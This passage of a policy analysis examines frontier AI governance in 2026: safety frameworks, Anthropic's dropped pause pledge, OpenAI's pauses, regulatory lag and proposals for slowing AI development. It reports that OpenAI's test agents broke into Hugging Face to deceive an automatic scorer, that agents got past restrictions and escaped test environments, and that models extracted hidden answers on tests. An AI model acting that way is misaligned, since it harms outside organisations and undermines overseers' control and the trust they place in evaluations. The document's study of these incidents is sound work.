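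The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outsider has to agree. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four more times by 8 July. In the July amendment, Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research if AI tools were making research much faster but other factors kept the overall rate of progress steady. That is defensible, since the company wants to detect runaway acceleration. But some of its strictest commitments apply only to models that cross this threshold, so Anthropic was also deciding when those commitments would begin.

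SB 53 makes companies follow the frameworks they publish, but OpenAI and Anthropic now publish separate documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) released its version in May and explained that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The attorney general may therefore be unable to enforce a promise under SB 53 if it appears only in the internal policy.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

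Anthropic used to describe its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if a careful company pauses and its rivals don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to the news site Semafor.

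Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous test results made a weak case, and the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. It also expected later models to need some safeguards that no single company could provide. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

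Williams and Freund add that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause or pay for expensive safeguards.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals. It still commits to delaying a model in two situations, both of which require that the model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close rivals can already make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs.

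Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy and considers it likely enough to plan for. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances, and in the current text it says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision open.

In their analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer thought the danger was serious. They doubted that a report admitting high risk would cause the same alarm if the company released the model anyway. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding new reports. Anthropic could have promised more on its own, they pointed out, such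 as minimum spending on its safety goals.

They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour. But if they were right, the best-known voluntary promise in the industry was unlikely to stop a release when keeping it went against the company's interests.

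### What happens if a rival relaxes its rules

Anthropic's old pledge had always contained an exception. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

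OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The Decoder reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not increase the overall risk. The condition matters, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

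Such clauses keep a careful company from being the only one held back by caution. They also mean that one careless release could give several developers a reason to relax their rules at once.

### The July attack

Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though no one at OpenAI had decided to attack it. The main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's security team stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

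Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The FBI therefore learned of the attack from the victim before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

OpenAI's managers could have stopped the agents but did not know what the agents were doing. A safety framework cannot help in that position because it only sets out what to do about a danger people have noticed. OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded sooner based on some early signals.

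The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's investigation, and outside security advisers helped with it (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved, but only between 7 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They said that, except where their report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

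Even this limited access allowed outside researchers to correct OpenAI's account. OpenAI had first said that its agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. The researchers found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Misunderstanding why its agents misbehaved could lead a company to fix the wrong problem.

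METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for the causes of the behaviour. METR admits this could take weeks or months. OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in, and METR called the access it gave an excellent precedent.

### OpenAI's August pause

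After the attack, OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A second concern was that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. OpenAI made the two-week training pause public on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which suggests that the pause had already ended.

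OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of other projects involving Astra or hacking also had to wait for tougher security. OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great. Its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

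In its two main accounts of the pause, OpenAI does not name the person or committee that ordered it, or any outsider who could confirm that the training had stopped. The Next Web reports that in July the company had dissolved the team responsible for its safety framework. OpenAI now plans to rewrite the framework and involve outside organisations.

The delay seems to have made Astra safer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests in a test designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the July attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of attempts and Astra never did. However, OpenAI ran both tests itself, and Astra sometimes detects that it is being observed. OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra within four weeks of warning that it might be too dangerous.

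### Anthropic's response and OpenAI's second pause

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own records and found that three of its models had also broken into real organisations during tests. The earliest case dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency, so Anthropic took about three months to discover and disclose it.

In mid-August Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Halting the tests reduces the chance of another break-in, but it delays evidence about what the models can do.

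OpenAI's stronger controls did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had also paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the company would decide when the pause ended.

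It is unclear how long the pause lasted. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a safety report for a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. No headline there between 7 October and 9 November announces the end of the pause.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public learned this on 28 September from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company's own tests stopping a model's public release, but outsiders could not examine the results or find out how close the company had come to releasing it.

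### Did internal governance work?

The pauses are evidence for internal governance. OpenAI slowed Astra before the model had harmed anyone, based on evidence the company called preliminary. It accepted delays while Anthropic said it did not need to pause. With a stock market listing ahead, OpenAI could have lost money as well as time. Its decision weakens the claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down alone.

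However, the pause lasted only two weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A two-week pause would use up about 4% of that lead. A company willing to stop for two weeks might still refuse to stop for six months, the sort of pause Anthropic's old pledge might have required.

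OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew of its role, the government had shown in June that it could force a model offline, and SB 53 gave OpenAI a legal reason to follow its framework. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have paused if Hugging Face had kept quiet and no official had been watching.

The strongest evidence against relying on internal governance is that OpenAI made its largest changes only after its agents had attacked another company. The companies had already had warnings. In May 2026 METR published a study of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all contributed information to the study.

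Executives can evidently stop a project once they know it is dangerous, but in July they found out too late. A law requiring approval before release would not have helped, because the attack happened during testing. Inspectors inside the company might have helped if they had looked for the right signs and had the authority to stop the work.

### Slowing the technology instead of hurrying the law

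Most proposals for closing the gap between technology and law try to speed up the law, but some people would slow the technology instead. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give safety research and testing another year or two. He also thinks researchers could do more with that time now than a few years ago, because today's models make safety research much more productive.

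According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and then seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The rest of the plan depends on competitors and governments, which is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

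In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) compares six rules for slowing a developer, most of them based on options that the AI Futures Project listed.

| Rule | Effect on the developer | What an inspector must check |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | All computing power serves customers, and none goes to research | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Work on new abilities stops, and its computing power goes to safety | That the work has stopped and the safety research is genuine |
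| Compute floors | Customers and safety research get minimum shares, such as 70% and 25% | How the company classifies its computing power, and what safety research it publishes |
| Safety floor | Some computing power moves from customers to safety research | The same |
| Delayed research models | Staff developing new abilities must use an older model, for example from nine months earlier | Which model they use |
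| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe must stay below a limit, such as 1% | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

A pause avoids the danger of building a stronger model, but not the danger from models already in use. Rules about computing power make the schedule predictable but let the risk vary, while a risk ceiling limits the risk but allows delays. Risk still accumulates under a strict ceiling. A developer that kept its risk of causing a catastrophe at 1% a month would have about a 26% chance of causing one over 30 months.

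Gan asks whether a government could promise both to keep risk below a ceiling and to limit delay enough that a rival would not overtake the leader. The answer depends on how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.

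Bringing that danger down to the ceiling means halving it about 5.8 times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so the work would take roughly 17 months. A government willing to accept a year's delay would allow 30 months for the whole period. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough, and it would be impossible to keep both promises.

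Gan proposes that developers do the safety research first and then follow their original schedule. The scenario assumes that computing power quadruples every year, so work that takes half of a developer's computing power now would take only an eighth a year later. The developer could spend the rest on more safety research. In the most cautious version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a version that starts with 7.5 months of research would reduce that loss to about 4%.

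These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so they illustrate the trade-off but do not predict the outcome. The model also assumes that computing power keeps growing while customers get nothing, but investors might not fund new data centres during a two-year break in service. It leaves out the rival, whose reaction could determine whether a government keeps the policy.

Another problem with the risk ceiling is that assessors would have to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe, and there is no established way to do this. An inspector can measure computing power more easily, but would still have to decide whether a project counts as safety research. Many projects could make a model both safer and more capable.

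Slowing the technology would give legislators more time, but a mandatory slowdown would itself require a law, and passing one is slow. Developers could agree to a voluntary slowdown sooner, but each could leave the agreement when it became expensive, as Anthropic did with its own pledge.

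## How long the lag is across the cases, and how long it may last

The wait for a binding rule has ranged from three days to more than five years, and some practices still have no rule. The table's starting points differ because the EU proposed its law before anyone had built the models it now covers, while the American states made an existing company practice a legal requirement.

| Case | Starting point | Enacted | In force | Power to penalise | First penalty known by early December 2026 | Can an official stop a release? |
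|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | Duties from August 2025 | August 2026 | None | Yes, but the company needs no prior approval |
| California SB 53 | First safety framework, September 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Not yet in force | No |
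| Illinois SB 315 | Same | July 2026 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | January 2027 | Not yet in force | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft bill, June 2026 | Not passed | – | – | – | Yes, if passed |
| White House Accord | Agreement, September 2026 | Voluntary | First deadline 31 December 2026 | None | – | No |
| Export order against Anthropic | Model release, 9 June 2026 | Statute of 2018 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None, as Anthropic complied | Yes |
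| Open-weight releases | First Llama model, February 2023 | No separate law | EU and state laws apply above their thresholds | As in those laws | None | Only before publication |
| Staged or vetted release | GPT-2, February 2019 | No law requires it | – | – | – | – |

The lag from Anthropic's first safety framework was about 27 months in California. It will be 39 months in New York and 51 in Illinois, where frameworks become mandatory only in 2028.

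The three-day case relied on a statute that was already eight years old, so officials did not have to wait for legislation. The Commerce Department acted quickly again in November, when it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company suspected of smuggling restricted chips to China. The blacklisting came less than four weeks after a newspaper report about one of the company's former executives. Even with an existing power, though, officials still have to act, and Lau and colleagues note that the department's agents had already spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025.

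### From years to doublings

A year of delay matters more when the technology is changing faster. METR, one of the two organisations that studied the attack on Hugging Face, measures progress with a "time horizon," which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

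In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 130.8 days since 2023 and every 88.6 days since 2024. (It corrected a statistical mistake in March, so these figures are approximate.) Dividing a regulatory lag by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that took place while the law was on its way:

doublings = lag ÷ doubling time

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to fine model providers 1,929 days later, on 2 August 2026. At the full-series rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, that is about 9.8 doublings, or growth of roughly 900 times.

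The true figure is probably higher, because progress sped up during those years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is about 10.5 doublings in a little more than three years.

California legislated much faster, but the models were improving faster too. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced. At the rate since 2024, the horizon doubled about four times in that year.

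METR published an update on 20 November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, four months is a reasonable assumption for the doubling time in the near future. The next table applies that rate and the slower full-series rate to a federal statute, counting from 1 December 2026. The first two dates are the earliest for federal safety frameworks and outside verifiers if Trump signed the July text of the FRONTIER Act by the end of June 2027. The third allows another year.

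| Statute binds at the end of | Doublings at 4 months | Growth | Doublings at 196.5 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 4.75 | 27 times | 2.9 | 8 times |
| December 2028 | 6.25 | 76 times | 3.9 | 15 times |
| December 2029 | 9.25 | 610 times | 5.7 | 53 times |

If models' horizon starts at a working week and grows at the faster rate, it would reach about half a year of human work by mid-2028 and about 12 years by the end of 2029. It is hard to think of a self-contained task that would take one person 12 years, which suggests that the measure stops making sense well before then.

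### What a doubling does not measure

The measure already had problems at much shorter lengths. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set of tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so plausible values for its horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, which should help, but their human times are also estimates.

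Models also cheat on tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR found that the test result depended heavily on how it detected and counted these attempts.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point. A computer can score its tasks, mistakes rarely have consequences, and its human testers resemble newly hired freelancers more than experienced staff who know the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, but it also found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute levels. Witkin's objection is therefore stronger against any particular measurement than against the claim that models are improving quickly.

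Even a perfectly measured doubling would not mean that the danger had doubled. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. One doubling might enable a model to break into a hospital's network, and the next might add little. The danger also depends on what the model can access and how well the hospital defends itself.

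The 9.8 doublings are more relevant to rules that depend on a technical measure, such as a threshold for training computation, because progress makes those rules obsolete. A duty to report serious incidents works much the same for weak and strong models. The doublings do not mean that AI became 900 times as dangerous while Europe legislated, or that the AI Act was that far out of date.

### The legal calendar and the forecasts

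The main legal dates run from January 2027, when New York's and Illinois's laws take effect, to mid-2028, the earliest that federal safety frameworks could become compulsory. Some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research within that period. Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, wrote in November that an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, seemed likely in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him alongside Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of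 2028. OpenAI's own target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

Much of this alarm followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Human researchers were still in control. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the central conclusion largely on trust.

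Other analysts think the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that agents there manage much shorter tasks than forecast. He adds that the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

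Models also showed weak judgment in METR's November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weakness probably arises because developers improve models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration it measured since 2024 may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

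OpenAI's figures partly support both groups. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than the working week on METR's tests. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. So Naam is right about the level, but growth was fast. In March the agents succeeded at only 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and in October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam's slower growth is for an 80% success rate, which matters more to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised.

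Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Naam finds that the AI Futures Project's original scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do.

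If the forecasters who expect fast progress are right, laboratories will automate their research under the EU's AI Act and a few state laws, none of which requires them to get permission first. Congress may have years to prepare if progress is slower. Even then, a law that becomes binding in 2028 comes too late for dangers that don't require AI to have good research judgment, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

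### Forecasts of regulation

Forecasts of AI law are much less precise than forecasts of AI itself. The most systematic attempt to forecast AI law is a survey of European experts by Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements as well as consensus. In mid-2024, 29 policymakers, academics, campaigners and industry representatives took part in at least one of two rounds.

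In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only 9% thought it likely that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger models within a few years. About 28% expected strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, although 86% wanted them. 34% thought the AI Act was likely to be future-proof, while 24% thought this unlikely.

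The survey had few respondents, although 203 people were invited. Only two people from industry answered the first round, so it is not surprising that few respondents worried about regulation driving companies away. The question about keeping up also covers ten years and gives no date for any particular law. The survey is better evidence that specialists expected a lag than of how long it will last.

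American politicians have been more specific, but mostly about bills they want to pass. In late November, Jay Obernolte still hoped to get his summer bill through the House before Democrats take over on 3 January, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Ted Lieu said Congress could pass his "kill switch" bill in the same session. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said passing an AI bill was "certainly" impossible before the midterms and "likely" impossible in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). He was promoting a kill switch that companies would control themselves, which he thought was the only idea with a chance.

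The next Congress has better prospects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told WFTV in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto. Even so, 2028 remains a more realistic date than 2027 for comprehensive federal duties on developers.

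### Does a disaster end the delay?

A serious accident can lead legislators to act within months. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine that contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. No federal law then required companies to test medicines for safety. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir," a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol. In June 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and that requirement took effect immediately.

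Sarbanes-Oxley, the 2002 law on corporate accounting, followed a similar course. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts, but reform was still moving slowly the following June. That month the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted misstating almost $4 billion in expenses. Three weeks later the Senate voted 97 to 0 for a strict bill, and President George W. Bush signed the final version on 30 July.

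Both laws came about eight months after the first scandal. Less than five months have passed since the Hugging Face attack, and eight months would end in March 2027, so the lack of a federal statute so far proves little. But the disasters mainly shortened the last stage of lawmaking. Congress had been working on drug reform since 1933, and a Senate committee had approved the accounting bill a week before WorldCom's admission. One of the accounting law's best-known duties, the requirement that large companies report on their internal financial controls, did not apply until late 2004, more than two years after the law passed.

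These examples are also famous because they led to laws. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Congress responded in 2018 by making credit freezes free but did not pass a general data security law.

The 2026 incidents resemble the Equifax case more closely. They alarmed specialists but caused no reported deaths, and Hugging Face stopped the worst attack itself. Trump offered a voluntary Accord and opposed binding rules, while Roosevelt and Bush were willing to sign legislation. The Republicans who controlled both chambers of Congress had focused mostly on innovation, according to WFTV.

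Legislators did not agree on a remedy either. By mid-September they had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

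Acting quickly did not guarantee that a bill fit the problem either. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. The bill would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order issued under it. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

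Congress would be better prepared to respond to a disaster in 2027, because the FRONTIER Act already contains a detailed power to suspend models. If many people died, legislators could pass that part within weeks and leave the rest for later. Relying on this would be reckless, though, because the first disaster might do more damage than a later law could repair.

### Rules that adapt

Legislators can shorten the next lag by authorizing some later updates in the original law, as the EU did when it let the Commission update the AI Act's computation threshold. Ojanen and colleagues found that 78% of the experts in their second round considered such updates important for keeping the AI Act current. 84% said the same about staff and money for enforcement, and regulators also need knowledgeable staff to decide when to change a threshold.

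A legislature can go further with an automatic trigger, a duty written in advance that starts when a measurable condition is met. For example, a law could require outside inspectors in a laboratory once AI doubles the speed of the laboratory's research. This would avoid another round of drafting and voting, where most of the delay arises.

It is difficult to find a measure that companies and courts will accept. If a law had set the trigger at a 40-hour time horizon, Anthropic could have disputed the result for Opus 4.6 for months, because the model's plausible range extends both above and below 40 hours. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the model was the same. A legal duty tied to such a figure could start or stop because someone improved the test. Marchant describes a similar problem with the Clean Air Act,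 whose requirements stopped making sense when the ozone standard changed.

Measurement is getting harder, as METR reports in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A trigger based on the speed of research would also depend on evidence that Anthropic has treated as a trade secret. OpenAI says the law should require laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development. That would help, but companies that chose their own measures could influence when the duty began.

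A better trigger would list several conditions, any one of which would start the duty, such as a serious incident, a test result from a government laboratory or a large increase in training computation. It should also set a date by which the duty starts regardless, so that a dispute over measurement cannot postpone it indefinitely. Agency deadlines also matter. Lieu's bill would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules, so if the department met the deadline, the rules would take about three-quarters of the four-month doubling time.

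A standing power to suspend a model lets an official respond to dangers the drafters never imagined, so the drafters don't have to choose the right number in advance. But the official could also use the power unfairly or not at all, so it works best alongside duties that take effect automatically.

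## Whether corporate form matters only until regulation binds

Some people expect corporate form to matter little in AI once a law sets the same minimum for every developer, just as passengers rarely ask who owns an airline because all airlines have to meet the same safety rules. If the Secretary of Commerce suspended a dangerous model under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to obey whether its directors answered to a charity, a trust or a single billionaire. A common rule also binds the company with the worst owners, which a rival's good corporate structure can't do.

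Legal scholars seldom say outright that corporate form matters only until regulation binds, but some of their arguments support the idea. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, study "guardians," people whom investors did not choose and who may put a company's mission ahead of its profits. They doubt that guardians do society much good if only one or two AI developers have them, because other developers will quickly take up any profitable projects the guarded ones give up. By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the structure of AI companies is a public concern because people now rely on AI for medical advice, legal research and teaching. It adds that a statement of good purpose does not restrain a company as a binding structure does.

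### Who can overrule management

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In December 2024 it proposed to remove the cap and leave the nonprofit with a large stake but no control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, insisted that the nonprofit keep control, and OpenAI changed its plan. In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed the business to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and the right to appoint every director.

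Fried and Reiter set out the main terms that the two attorneys general required:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider profit.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
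- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

Two state attorneys general regulated OpenAI, a frontier developer, through its corporate form, which they could do only because it had started as a nonprofit. This case does not fit the premise, which treats corporate form and regulation as alternatives. One objection, made in a Lawfare article, is that such an important decision should not rest with two attorneys general applying old rules to a new technology.

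The terms are in force and cover the decision to release a model, but enforcement is their weak point. The attorneys general can in principle step in if the Foundation neglects its mission, but Fried and Reiter suspect they lack the will, the means or the political influence to do it well. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law instead. The Foundation is also less independent of the company than its name implies, since all but one of its directors sat on the company's board when the structure began.

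Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, but its charter does not require directors to ignore profit in safety decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect most of the board. The seven co-founders hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the trust or the co-founders on the matters each controls.

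The Trust's majority is four of seven directors, and it does not fully control the fourth seat. It nominates that director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment, and the founders will probably control that committee, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee. The Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), so it would have to act through the directors it elects.

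In May 2026, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could still change the Trust without the trustees' consent, under a provision that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch." Since the company's stock market listing in November, dissolving the Trust has required the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*. Investors can therefore no longer remove the Trust alone, and any one founder can block its dissolution. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns in the same article that founders and employees could combine against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing.

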